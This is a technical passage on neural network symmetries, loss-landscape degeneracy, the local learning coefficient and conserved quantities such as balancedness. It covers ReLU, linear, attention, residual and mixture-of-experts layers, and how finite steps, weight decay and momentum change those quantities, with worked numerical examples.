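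Linear independence requires $k\le h$, so this simple argument only covers batches no larger than the layer's width. It doesn't cover a million tokens in a layer of 4,096 neurons, for example. Zhao, Ganev and co-authors wanted networks that differ on new inputs, because averaging exactly equivalent networks, which all make the same mistakes, doesn't help. A data-dependent symmetry turns one trained model into several that perform similarly but make different mistakes. The researchers report preliminary evidence that ensembles of these models are more robust to some adversarial attacks, which alter inputs on purpose to cause errors. For interpretability, this means that two networks can agree on every example a researcher has tested but still differ internally and give different outputs on other inputs.

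### Degeneracy that exact symmetry does not capture

Trained networks mostly have directions in which the loss rises very slowly, and counting exact symmetries misses these. The local learning coefficient measures them. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Take a minimum $w^*$ of the loss $L$, averaged over the whole data distribution, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

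$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda=d/2$. An exactly flat direction contributes nothing. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore means more degeneracy.

The duplicate neurons illustrate what the exponent adds. Suppose the target is $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, the loss is squared error, and the inputs are spread evenly over an interval around $-1$. Moving the two breakpoints to $-1-s$ and $-1+s$ changes the output by at most $s$, over an interval of length $2s$, so the loss grows like $s^3$. The loss grows quadratically with changes to the slope and intercept, and the other three dimensions are exactly flat. Each quadratic direction contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$ and the cubic one contributes $1/3$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac13=\tfrac43$.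 Half the Jacobian's rank would give 1, because the rank doesn't include the cubic direction. Counting $\tfrac12$ for each of the three directions left after removing the exact symmetries would give $\tfrac32$. If the target had two separate breakpoints, one for each neuron, $\lambda$ would be 2.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the exponent by sampling weights near $w^*$. Their sampler takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step, with a spring-like penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$ that keeps the weights close to the start. The estimate is

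$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples and the expectation runs over the sampled weights. The noise pushes the weights a long way in flat directions at almost no cost in loss, so a degenerate minimum produces a small average rise. The result depends on the step size, the penalty $\gamma$ and the length of the run. The penalty also uses ordinary distance between weights, so the estimate can differ between two equivalent networks although the true coefficient is the same along an orbit. Comparing estimates from one model under fixed settings is safer than reading meaning into a single value.

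In language models, researchers have mostly used the coefficient to follow training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked it in a small transformer with two attention layers. The estimate changed during the same periods as the model's behaviour and internal structure, for example when induction heads formed, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The authors call the evidence suggestive, and the timing alone doesn't show that degeneracy drives the change. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) varied only one head's weights at a time, or measured the loss on one kind of text, such as code. The resulting curves separated heads with different roles and led the researchers to a circuit for multi-token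 phrases that they had not known about. This is closer to interpretability than tracking training is, but they still had to examine the heads by other means to learn what they did.

The measure also works on larger models, at least as an indicator of compressibility. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compressed models from Pythia, a family of open language models, using methods such as storing the weights at lower precision or factorising the weight matrices. Estimates of the coefficient correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models could be compressed. The coefficient can therefore indicate how much of a network's weight space matters, but not what the network computes.

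### Which degeneracies are evidence about the computation

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of degeneracy inside a network, each of which depends on both the data and the weights.

**Dependent activations.** If a fixed linear combination of a layer's activations, $c^\top a(x)$, is zero on every data point, then adding $uc^\top$ to the next weight matrix, for any vector $u$, doesn't change any output on the data. This happens, for example, when two neurons are duplicates ($a_1-a_2=0$) or when a neuron is dead. The layer then carries fewer independent signals than it has neurons, so an explanation of the layer can track fewer quantities. Low-dimensional inputs can also cause this dependence, and one has to rule them out before attributing it to training. A natural comparison is the same layer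 with its initial weights.

**Dependent gradients.** The gradient of the output with respect to a layer's activations is one vector for each data point. If these vectors all lie in a proper subspace, small changes to the activations orthogonal to that subspace do not affect the output. The duplicates also have this property because the gradients at the two neurons are proportional, which is why their breakpoints could move apart. This degeneracy is direct evidence that the later layers do not use whatever the layer represents in those orthogonal directions, even if a probe could easily read it. It only holds to first order, so a large change to the activations may still affect the output.

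**Synchronised neurons.** If two ReLU neurons fire on exactly the same data points, their nonlinearity acts as one shared switch, and one can mix the two by an invertible matrix close to the identity. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ both fire on the inputs 0 and 1, and neither fires on $-3$. An explanation can then simplify the pair to one switched linear map, but should not attach a meaning to each neuron separately. The synchrony needs to be checked on fresh data, since on an input of $-1.5$ only the second neuron would fire.

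Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network unaffected by these degeneracies will be easier to interpret. They propose the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for the activations that removes the linear dependences.

Other degeneracies are much less informative. Dead neurons and hidden boundaries, like rescaling, also occur in random networks. Finding one in a trained model is mainly a reason not to interpret certain parameters, such as a dead neuron's outgoing weights or the exact bias of a neuron whose boundary the next layer hides. A dependence among activations or gradients is more interesting if it appeared during training and persists on unseen data.

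## Quantities that stay constant under idealised training

The gradient is perpendicular to the generator of every continuous symmetry, so a gradient step has no component along the generator. This restriction can keep some function of the weights constant throughout training.

Gradient flow makes the argument exact. Write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights and $\dot\theta$ for its rate of change, so that gradient flow is the equation $\dot\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)$. Suppose that the generator $\chi(\theta)$ of a symmetry is itself the gradient of some function $h$ of the weights. Then, by the chain rule,

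$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\nabla h\cdot\dot\theta=-\chi\cdot\nabla L=0,$$

and $h$ keeps its starting value. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, recover the best-known conserved quantities in this way.

A ReLU neuron has incoming weights $w$, a bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$. The generator of its rescaling symmetry is $(w,b,-v)$, the gradient of $\tfrac12(\|w\|^2+b^2-\|v\|^2)$. The neuron's balancedness, $\|w\|^2+b^2-\|v\|^2$, therefore stays constant. Both $\|w\|^2+b^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ can grow or shrink during training, but they must change by the same amount.

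Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, require a conserved quantity $h$ to stay constant for every dataset. On a single dataset, gradient flow follows one curve from each starting point, and near any point where the weights are moving, a network with $D$ weights has $D-1$ independent functions that are constant along these curves. These functions only describe the curves, so a definition based on one dataset would be almost empty. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, also defend the requirement because it isolates the influence of the architecture and the training rule. Since the loss on a dataset is an average over examples, the requirement means that $\nabla h$ must be perpendicular to the loss gradient of every possible training example.

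### One small network from start to finish

The smallest example has two weights and computes $f(x)=uvx$. With one training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, and gradient flow is

$$\dot u=-(uv-1)\,v,\qquad \dot v=-(uv-1)\,u.$$

Both $u^2$ and $v^2$ change at the rate $-2uv(uv-1)$, so $u^2-v^2$ stays constant. If training starts from $u=2$ and $v=1$, the constant is 3. Training ends when $uv=1$, so the final weights satisfy $u^2-1/u^2=3$. This gives $u^2=(3+\sqrt{13})/2$, and the weights end near $(1.817,\,0.550)$.

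The curvature of the loss at this endpoint depends on the direction. It is zero along the generator $(u,-v)$ and $u^2+v^2$ in the direction perpendicular to it. From the identity $(u^2+v^2)^2=(u^2-v^2)^2+4(uv)^2$, the largest curvature is $\sqrt{9+4}=\sqrt{13}$, about 3.606. Other starting points with the same product $uv=2$ lead elsewhere:

| Start $(u,v)$ | $u^2-v^2$ | End | Largest curvature |
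|---|---|---|---|
| $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ | 0 | $(1,\,1)$ | 2 |
| $(2,\,1)$ | 3 | $(1.817,\,0.550)$ | 3.606 |
| $(4,\,0.5)$ | 15.75 | $(3.977,\,0.251)$ | 15.876 |

All three networks compute $2x$ before training and $x$ afterwards. The weight of 3.977 in the last one is large only because of the starting weights, so its size is not evidence that the connection matters a great deal. The curvature, however, does affect training, because it limits the step size that gradient descent can use.

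The orbit of the solution $(1,1)$ is the curve $uv=1$ with both weights positive. Along this curve, $u^2-v^2$ takes every real value exactly once. The conserved quantity is therefore a coordinate along the orbit, and its starting value determines which of the equivalent solutions training reaches.

It also affects the speed of learning. Writing $z=uv$ and $\delta=u^2-v^2$, the two equations combine into

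$$\dot z=-(z-1)\sqrt{\delta^2+4z^2}.$$

This equation is for the function alone, and the starting weights enter it only through the constant $\delta$. At $z=2$, the square root is 4 for the balanced start and 5 for $(2,1)$. Marcotte and colleagues derive a similar equation for a linear neuron with one weight on one side and several on the other. They stress that only very special networks allow such a reduction.

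The equation $u^2-v^2=3$ describes two separate curves, one with $u$ positive and one with $u$ negative. Gradient flow cannot jump between them, so from $(2,1)$ it cannot reach $(-1.817,-0.550)$, even though those weights give the same function and the same balance as $(1.817,0.550)$. As Tran and colleagues point out, a conserved quantity therefore need not be a function of $u^2-v^2$ alone, since it can take different values on the two curves.

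### Linear layers and normalised weights

For two linear layers in a row, let the matrix $g$ in the symmetry $W_1\to gW_1$, $W_2\to W_2g^{-1}$ start at the identity and move in the direction of a matrix $M$. The generator is then $(MW_1,\,-W_2M)$. When $M$ is symmetric, this is the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(M\,(W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2)\bigr).$$

Every symmetric $M$ gives such a conserved quantity, so the whole matrix $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ stays constant. Each diagonal entry is the balancedness of one hidden unit. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two units' incoming weights minus the inner product of their outgoing weights. In a ReLU layer without biases, generally only the diagonal entries stay constant, because the activation function breaks the symmetries that mix units.

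For weights $w$ that feed a normalisation step, the generator of the rescaling is $w$ itself, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. The length of the weight vector stays constant, and gradient flow only turns it. Yang and Ziyin treat this as one case of a wider rule. If multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output $f$ by $c^m$, as in a ReLU network with $m$ layers and no biases, then

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2=-m\,f\cdot\nabla\ell(f),$$

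where $\ell(f)$ is the loss as a function of the output. The total size of the weights changes at a rate that the outputs determine. Normalisation is the case $m=0$, where the rate is zero.

The symmetry of a softmax layer adds the same vector to every row of the weight matrix. The conserved quantities are its column sums, one for each input coordinate. These are the only examples so far that are linear in the weights.

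Permutations and sign flips have no generator, so the derivation does not apply to them, but they still restrict training from special starting points. Yang and Ziyin show that if two neurons are identical, so that swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, the swap also leaves the gradient unchanged. The two neurons therefore receive identical updates and stay identical whatever the dataset.

### A symmetry without a conserved quantity

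The small linear network of Nguyen and Montúfar, which has more symmetries than conserved quantities, computes $f(x)=UV^\top x$, where $U$ and $V$ are $2\times2$ matrices, so it has two hidden units and eight weights. The columns $v_1$ and $v_2$ of $V$ hold the weights into the two units, and the columns $u_1$ and $u_2$ of $U$ hold the weights out of them. Four independent symmetries act on the hidden units:

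| Change to the hidden units | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|
| Rescale unit 1 | $\|u_1\|^2-\|v_1\|^2$ |
| Rescale unit 2 | $\|u_2\|^2-\|v_2\|^2$ |
| Mix the units by a symmetric matrix | $u_1\cdot u_2-v_1\cdot v_2$ |
| Rotate the units into each other | none |

The rotation's generator moves $u_1$ in the direction of $u_2$ and $u_2$ in the direction of $-u_1$, and does the same to $v_1$ and $v_2$. No function has this generator as its gradient. Following the generator takes the weights around a closed loop, and a function rises along its gradient, so the function would have to be higher at the end of the loop than at the start, which is the same point.

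This blocks the direct derivation, but it does not prove that the rotation has no conserved quantity. For example, a network that computes $(a^2+b^2)x$ also has a rotation symmetry, with generator $(-b,a)$. Its loss gradient is always parallel to $(a,b)$, so training keeps the ratio $b/a$ constant. The gradient of that ratio is $(-b,a)/a^2$, which is the generator divided by $a^2$. Proving that the rotation in the $2\times2$ network has no conserved quantity therefore also means ruling out quantities whose gradient is the generator multiplied by a function of the weights, which requires a way to count conserved quantities.

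### Counting conserved quantities

Marcotte and colleagues count the directions in which training can push the weights. Each training example pushes the weights along its own loss gradient, and a conserved quantity cannot change in any of these directions. In the $2\times2$ network, the loss depends on the weights only through the four entries of $UV^\top$. If $U$ and $V$ are invertible, the set of all possible examples pushes the weights in four independent directions. The network has eight weights, so it can have at most $8-4=4$ independent conserved quantities. Quantities are independent if their gradients are linearly independent, so $h$ and $h^2$ count as one.

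Four is only an upper limit, because alternating between datasets can move the weights in further directions. A car cannot roll sideways, yet a driver can get it into a parking space beside it by alternating between steering and driving. Let $A$ and $B$ be the pushes from two datasets. Follow $A$ for a short time $\varepsilon$, then $B$, then $A$ backwards and $B$ backwards. If the pushes were the same at every weight setting, the four moves would cancel. In general they leave a displacement of about $\varepsilon^2$ in the direction

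$$[A,B]=(DA)\,B-(DB)\,A$$

or its opposite, where $DA$ is the matrix of derivatives of $A$. This direction is the Lie bracket of $A$ and $B$. A conserved quantity is constant along each of the four moves, so it cannot change along the bracket either.

In the $2\times2$ network, write $a_1$ for the first row of $U$ and $b_1,b_2$ for the rows of $V$.

1. The top-left entry of $UV^\top$ is $a_1\cdot b_1$. Its gradient $A$ adds $b_1$ to $a_1$, and $a_1$ to $b_1$.
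2. The top-right entry is $a_1\cdot b_2$. Its gradient $B$ adds $b_2$ to $a_1$, and $a_1$ to $b_2$.
3. The bracket $[A,B]$ leaves $a_1$ alone, adds $b_2$ to $b_1$ and subtracts $b_1$ from $b_2$. This rotates the rows of $V$.

No single dataset can move the weights in this direction when $U$ and $V$ are invertible. Other pairs of entries give a rotation of the rows of $U$ in the same way. Together, the two rotations add one dimension to the original four, and further brackets add no more. The total is five, so there are exactly $8-5=3$ independent conserved quantities, and none of them comes from the rotation of the hidden units.

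The general theorem follows the same recipe: add brackets until no new directions appear, and subtract the resulting dimension from the number of weights. Provided that this dimension is the same at all nearby weight settings, the answer is the exact number of independent conserved quantities there. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the brackets add nothing, and the count is one per hidden neuron as long as no two neurons share a boundary. The balancednesses are therefore the complete list. For two linear layers with $k$ hidden units, the count is

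$$\tfrac12\,s\,(2k+1-s),$$

where $s$ is the rank of the matrix that stacks $U$ on top of $V$, and the formula requires this to be the largest rank possible. If the hidden layer is no wider than the input and output together, $s=k$ and the count is $k(k+1)/2$, one for each independent entry of the balancedness matrix. In a wider hidden layer, some entries follow from others.

Marcotte and colleagues also wrote a program that does the count. On the deeper ReLU and linear networks they tried, it found no conserved quantities beyond the known ones, but they had no proof that this holds for more than two layers. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the method to training with momentum.

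Nguyen and Montúfar use the same two dimensions to compare symmetries with conserved quantities. For a network with $D$ weights and a smooth loss, let $p$ be the number of independent directions in which single examples can push the weights, and $q$ the number after adding all the brackets. If both are constant near the weights in question, the network has $D-p$ independent continuous symmetries of the loss on all datasets and $D-q$ independent conserved quantities. It therefore has $q-p$ more symmetries than conserved quantities, and the two counts are equal exactly when the brackets add no new independent directions. In the $2\times2$ network, $p=4$ and $q=5$, so the difference is one.

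Conversely, the theorem shows that every conserved quantity $h$ comes from a symmetry, because moving the weights along $\nabla h$ leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset. This symmetry may be unknown, and it may hold only for small moves. A network therefore can't have more conserved quantities than symmetries, but it can have far fewer. For $k$ hidden units between two wider linear layers, there are $k^2$ symmetries and $k(k+1)/2$ conserved quantities, and the difference is the number of independent rotations in $k$ dimensions.

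A gap means that the starting values of the conserved quantities do not fully determine which solution training reaches. They can still determine a lot about it. If the $2\times2$ network learns the identity function, then $UV^\top=I$, so the conserved matrix $C=U^\top U-V^\top V$ equals $U^\top U-(U^\top U)^{-1}$. Each eigenvalue $c$ of $C$ then gives a singular value $\sigma$ of $U$ (a factor by which $U$ stretches space) through the equation

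$$\sigma^2-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=c,$$

which is the equation from the two-weight example. As Nguyen and Montúfar found for tasks of this type, the starting weights determine the singular values of both learned matrices. One rotation angle remains open, and the data can influence it.

### Residual blocks

Each block in a residual network has a skip connection, which adds the block's input $x$ to the output $g(x)$ of its layers. The added $x$ does not depend on the block's weights. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) use this in *Transformative or Conservative?* to show that a block has the same conserved quantities with or without the skip connection. They also show that, for typical weights, stacking blocks neither adds nor removes conserved quantities that involve only one block's weights. This result covers deep stacks without normalisation layers, made of either convolutional ReLU blocks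 or transformer blocks with one attention head.

The last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next don't behave like two consecutive linear layers, even though no activation function separates them. The second matrix also acts on $x$, the input carried by the skip connection, so changing it to undo a change in the first matrix would alter how it transforms $x$. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for residual ReLU networks under mild conditions, no conserved quantity depends on these two matrices alone.

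Larger combinations of weights can still produce something new. Marcotte and colleagues give an example with one input and two blocks, the first computing $x+u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(vx)$ and the second $x'+s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(tx')$, where $x'$ is the first block's output. The two balancednesses $u^2-v^2$ and $s^2-t^2$ stay constant, as expected. But where $u$, $v$ and $t$ have the same sign, there is a third conserved quantity. On inputs that activate the neurons, the network computes

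$$(1+uv)(1+st)\,x,$$

and on all other inputs it computes $x$. One can therefore raise $uv$ and lower $st$ to compensate, which is a hidden symmetry between the blocks. If both blocks start balanced with all four weights positive, the third quantity is $uv+\ln(uv)-st-\ln(st)$. For a network with two residual blocks and more than one input, their numerical count found no such extras.

### Attention and other transformer layers

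In an attention head, the query and key matrices have a balancedness matrix like that of two linear layers, and so do the value and output matrices:

$$W_QW_Q^\top-W_KW_K^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_VW_V^\top-W_O^\top W_O.$$

In a head with 128 dimensions, each of these has 8,256 independent entries, while each pair has 16,384 dimensions of symmetry. The remaining 8,128 dimensions are rotations.

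Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that this list is complete for a layer with a single head and typical weights. They showed that the same quantities stay constant in every head of a multi-head layer, but left open whether there are others. Tran and colleagues then announced a proof that there are no others. They treat the layer's output as a function of complex inputs and compare the points at which its parts become infinite. This gives equations that every conserved quantity must satisfy.

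Nguyen and Montúfar object that this proof does not show that every solution of the equations is locally a function of the known quantities. The missing step is easy to supply because the equations for each pair of matrices are the same as those for a two-layer linear network, for which Marcotte and colleagues proved completeness in 2023. Nguyen and Montúfar's own proof uses this result. It requires the same rank and distinct-product conditions as the list of attention symmetries, and it also covers grouped-query attention.

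In grouped-query attention, the conserved quantities involve sums over the $g$ query heads in a group:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{g}W_{Q,i}W_{Q,i}^\top-W_KW_K^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_VW_V^\top-\sum_{i=1}^{g}W_{O,i}^\top W_{O,i}.$$

Training can shift weight between query heads in the same group without changing the sum. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups has a quarter as many conserved quantities as ordinary attention with 32 heads of the same size.

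Rotary position encoding removes far more conserved quantities. According to Tran and colleagues, only one number per rotary plane remains from the query-key matrix, the squared size of the plane's query weights minus the squared size of its key weights. A 128-dimensional head then has 64 conserved quantities from its queries and keys instead of 8,256. Each plane keeps two symmetries, a stretch and a rotation, but only the stretch produces a conserved quantity. The value-output matrix still stays constant. Nguyen and Montúfar's proof does not cover rotary attention, so the claim that this shorter list is complete depends on Tran and colleagues' argument.

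Tran and colleagues find that, for feed-forward layers with one hidden layer and no biases, the conserved quantities depend on the activation function. With GELU or the similar SiLU, there are none. In SwiGLU layers, the gated layers common in current language models, each hidden unit has one conserved quantity, the squared size of its outgoing weights minus the squared size of its weights in the linear branch. This quantity does not include the weights in the activated branch.

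Some models replace the feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, several such networks whose outputs a router combines using input-dependent shares. Each expert keeps its own conserved quantities. If the router uses a softmax, the sum of the rows of its weight matrix also stays constant. Tran and colleagues wrongly claim the same for routers that pass each score through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and then divide by the total. With two experts and scores of 0 and $\ln 3$, the first expert's share is 40%, but adding $\ln 3$ to both scores raises it to about 45%. Adding the same vector to every row can therefore change the output, so some training examples will change the sum of the rows.

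Most of these results concern a single layer, but a real transformer has many layers, with normalisation steps between them. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a component's conserved quantities stay conserved inside a larger network if the component's weights affect that network only through the function the component computes. For example, low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune language models, adds a product $AB$ of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix. The quantity $A^\top A-BB^\top$ stays constant whichever weight matrix in the model is adapted.

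It is harder to prove that a whole network has no other conserved quantities. Their theorem requires that the function of the whole network determine the function of every component, which fails, for example, when two linear layers follow each other. They do prove that the list is complete for many deep networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power $d$. Each neuron then conserves $\|w\|^2+b^2-d\,\|v\|^2$, where the factor $d$ appears because the incoming and outgoing weights scale differently. For deep linear networks with $\ell$ square layers of width $n$, they prove only that there are at most $(\ell-1)n^2$ independent conserved quantities, and the known balancedness matrices supply at most $(\ell-1)n(n+1)/2$. The known quantities are therefore conserved in a full transformer under gradient flow, but nobody has shown that there are no others.

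### When the training data have a symmetry

Restricting the training data limits the gradients that can move the weights, so more quantities might stay constant. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) study datasets that contain every transformed copy of each example, such as an image and its mirror image. The weights then move according to the average of the copies' gradients, and new conserved quantities can appear only if these averages cover fewer directions than the gradients of single examples.

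For many losses they cover just as many. Gallev and colleagues prove this for a finite group of transformations and a loss that is a function of only the inner product of output and label, where the function has a convergent Taylor series but is not a polynomial. The logistic loss for two classes is an example. Its Taylor series has infinitely many terms, and the copies contribute to these terms in different proportions as the label varies, so one can recover each copy's push from the averages. The proof excludes weights at which the network already responds to the transformations in a matching way. It also lets the labels be any real vectors, whereas class labels in practice take only a few values. It doesn't cover the cross-entropy over many tokens that language models use, which has a different form.

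Squared error has only linear and quadratic terms, so some of the pushes from separate examples can cancel when averaged. Gallev and colleagues work this out for a linear model with three weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. On arbitrary data it has no conserved quantities, because examples can push the weights in any direction. Now suppose that for every input $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ the dataset also contains its two cyclic shifts, $(x_3,x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_2,x_3,x_1)$, with the same label.

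Split the weights into their mean and their deviations from the mean. The data determine where the mean goes. The vector of deviations $d$ obeys $\dot d=-2\beta d$, where $\beta$ depends on the data but is the same for all three deviations. They shrink in proportion, and the ratio

$$\frac{w_1-w_2}{w_1+w_2-2w_3}$$

never changes. For example, the weights $(4,1,1)$ have mean 2 and deviations $(2,-1,-1)$, and the ratio is 1. If the mean later rises to 5 and the deviations halve, the weights are $(6,\,4.5,\,4.5)$ and the ratio is still 1.

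The data have only a discrete symmetry, but averaging gives the loss a continuous one, a rotation of the deviations. Unlike the rotation in the $2\times2$ network, this one produces a conserved quantity, because the pushes on the deviations always point towards or away from zero and the brackets add no new directions. Gallev and colleagues checked this with four random examples and their shifted copies. Over 150 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the ratio stayed constant almost to numerical precision, while without the copies it changed by several orders of magnitude more. It stayed so nearly constant because each finite step also multiplies all the deviations by the same factor, so its conservation doesn't depend on the idealisation of gradient flow.

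A second example, closer to a transformer, is Lightning Attention without its normalisation, which computes $XQK^\top X^\top XV$, where the rows of $X$ are the tokens and there is no softmax. If the dataset contains every rotation and reflection of the token vectors with unchanged labels, training with squared error preserves the subspace that the columns of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ span. In Gallev and colleagues' experiment, the tokens had eight dimensions and each of the three matrices had a single column, so the layer read at most a three-dimensional subspace. They approximated the full set of rotations and reflections with 4,096 random ones and their negatives. With these transformed copies of the data added, the subspace moved several orders of magnitude less than without them. The random starting weights determined this subspace, which a researcher examining the trained layer might mistake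 for something the layer had learned to attend to.

The general result of Gallev and colleagues covers networks that apply a weight-dependent linear map to fixed features of the input, such as linear and polynomial networks. Ordinary softmax attention and ReLU networks do not have this form. Gallev and colleagues also do not claim to have found every conserved quantity that symmetric data can produce.

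## How finite steps, noise and weight decay change the conserved quantities

Gradient flow moves the weights along a smooth curve on which balancedness is constant, but gradient descent takes straight steps that leave this curve. For the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ with loss $\tfrac12(uv-y)^2$, one can calculate the effect exactly. A step of size $\eta$ gives

$$u'=u-\eta(uv-y)\,v,\qquad v'=v-\eta(uv-y)\,u.$$

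In the difference $u'^2-v'^2$, the terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, which is why gradient flow conserves it. The terms proportional to $\eta^2$ remain:

$$u'^2-v'^2=\bigl(1-\eta^2(uv-y)^2\bigr)(u^2-v^2).$$

From $u=2$, $v=1$ and $y=1$, one step takes $u^2-v^2$ from 3 to 2.97 if $\eta=0.1$, and to 1.08 if $\eta=0.8$.

With the smaller step size, later steps change $u^2-v^2$ less because the error $uv-y$ shrinks. Training ends with $u^2-v^2$ at about 2.958, a total decrease of 1.4%, and the weights near $(1.807,\,0.553)$, while gradient flow ends near $(1.817,\,0.550)$. At $\eta=0.01$, the total decrease is about 0.1%. Each step changes the quantity by order $\eta^2$, but training with smaller steps takes proportionally more of them, so the total drift is roughly proportional to $\eta$.

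With $\eta=0.8$, the first step overshoots to $(1.2,\,-0.6)$, where the error is $-1.72$. The factor in the formula is then about $-0.89$, and because it is negative, the next step reverses the sign of the imbalance. Training settles near $(0.836,\,1.196)$, where $u^2-v^2$ is about $-0.73$ and the weight that started out smaller is now larger.

The rescaling symmetry itself is unaffected, since it does not depend on how the optimiser moves the weights. Only the conserved quantity does.

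The idea of "broken" conservation laws goes back to Kunin and colleagues, who worked out how the known quantities change under realistic training. Let $B$ be a ReLU neuron's balancedness, and let $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the loss gradients for its incoming weights (with the bias) and its outgoing weights. Weight decay of strength $\mu$ also shrinks every weight by the factor $1-\eta\mu$ at each step. After $n$ steps,

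$$B_n=(1-\eta\mu)^{2n}B_0+\eta^2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(1-\eta\mu)^{2(n-1-i)}\bigl(\|g_{\text{in}}^{(i)}\|^2-\|g_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\|^2\bigr).$$

The first term is what remains of the starting value, and the second is the accumulated effect of the finite steps. The side with the larger gradient grows relative to the other. In the two-weight network, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the smaller weight has the larger gradient and the imbalance shrinks. In a real neuron, either side can have the larger gradient.

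For weights that feed a normalisation step, the conserved quantity is the squared length of the weight vector. The gradient $g$ is perpendicular to this vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta^2\|g\|^2$ to the squared length. Without weight decay, the length can therefore never shrink. The column sums of a softmax layer's weight matrix are linear in the weights, so their change in each step has no term of order $\eta^2$. Plain gradient descent preserves them at any step size, apart from rounding errors.

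### Weight decay

Under gradient flow, weight decay at a constant rate $\mu$ makes $u^2-v^2$ shrink like $e^{-2\mu t}$, so $e^{2\mu t}(u^2-v^2)$ is conserved instead. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, for common losses, every conserved quantity with weight decay comes from one without it in the same way, by scaling the weights back up to undo the decay. Weight decay therefore makes the conserved quantities depend explicitly on time but adds no new ones.

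How much of the starting value survives depends on the step size, the decay strength and the number of steps. Kunin and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 100,000 images in batches of 256, which is about 39,000 steps. With their step size of 0.1, the formula gives these shares:

| Weight decay $\mu$ | Share of starting balancedness left | Share of starting column sum left |
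|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 46% | 68% |
| 0.0005 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 2% |

The table's balancedness column includes only the first term of the formula and omits the second, which comes from the finite steps. The column sums have no second term, so the table gives their full result.

If training reaches a point where the gradient and the decay cancel exactly, every balancedness is zero regardless of the starting weights, so a balanced network is not evidence that the starting weights were balanced. The calculation assumes that all the weights involved decay at the same rate. If a training recipe exempts biases from decay, for example, the balancedness of a neuron with a bias no longer shrinks by a fixed factor.

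For normalised weights, decay shortens the weight vector and each finite gradient step lengthens it, so the length can settle where the two effects cancel. Kunin and colleagues derive that the step size $\eta$ and the decay strength $\mu$ then determine how fast the vector turns. The angle per step is about $\sqrt{2\eta\mu}$ radians, or a quarter of a degree for $\eta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.0001$. At this point the length depends on the size of recent gradients rather than on the starting weights.

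### The test on an image network

Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, with and without batch normalisation and at the four decay strengths in the table. They tracked the column sums of the last layer, the squared norms of normalised channels, and the differences between the squared norms of consecutive convolutional layers.

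In their plots, the predicted curves lie almost exactly on the measured ones, but they report no numerical error. Without weight decay, the norms of the normalised channels rose steadily. The differences between layers followed complicated paths, except under strong weight decay, where they fell exponentially towards zero.

Only the column sums could be forecast before training, because their formula uses only the starting weights and the training settings. For the other two quantities, the researchers recorded the squared gradients during the same run and inserted them into the formula. The close agreement confirms that they identified the causes of the drift correctly, but it does not show that one could predict the final norms before training or reconstruct the starting norms from the final weights alone.

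### Momentum

Training with momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Each past gradient was perpendicular to the generator at the weights where it was computed. The generator has usually changed direction since then, so the accumulated step has a component along the current generator. The softmax column sums still stay constant without weight decay, because their generator always points in the same direction.

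In the limit of small steps with $\beta$ fixed, momentum only speeds up gradient flow by the factor $1/(1-\beta)$, so the usual quantities are still conserved. At a finite step size, momentum can make them drift faster. If the gradient changes slowly, the equations of Kunin and colleagues imply that each step changes the balancedness $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times as much as a plain gradient step of the same length, or 19 times as much for the common choice $\beta=0.9$. If independent noise dominates the gradients, momentum gives about the same drift as plain gradient descent with step size $\eta/(1-\beta)$.

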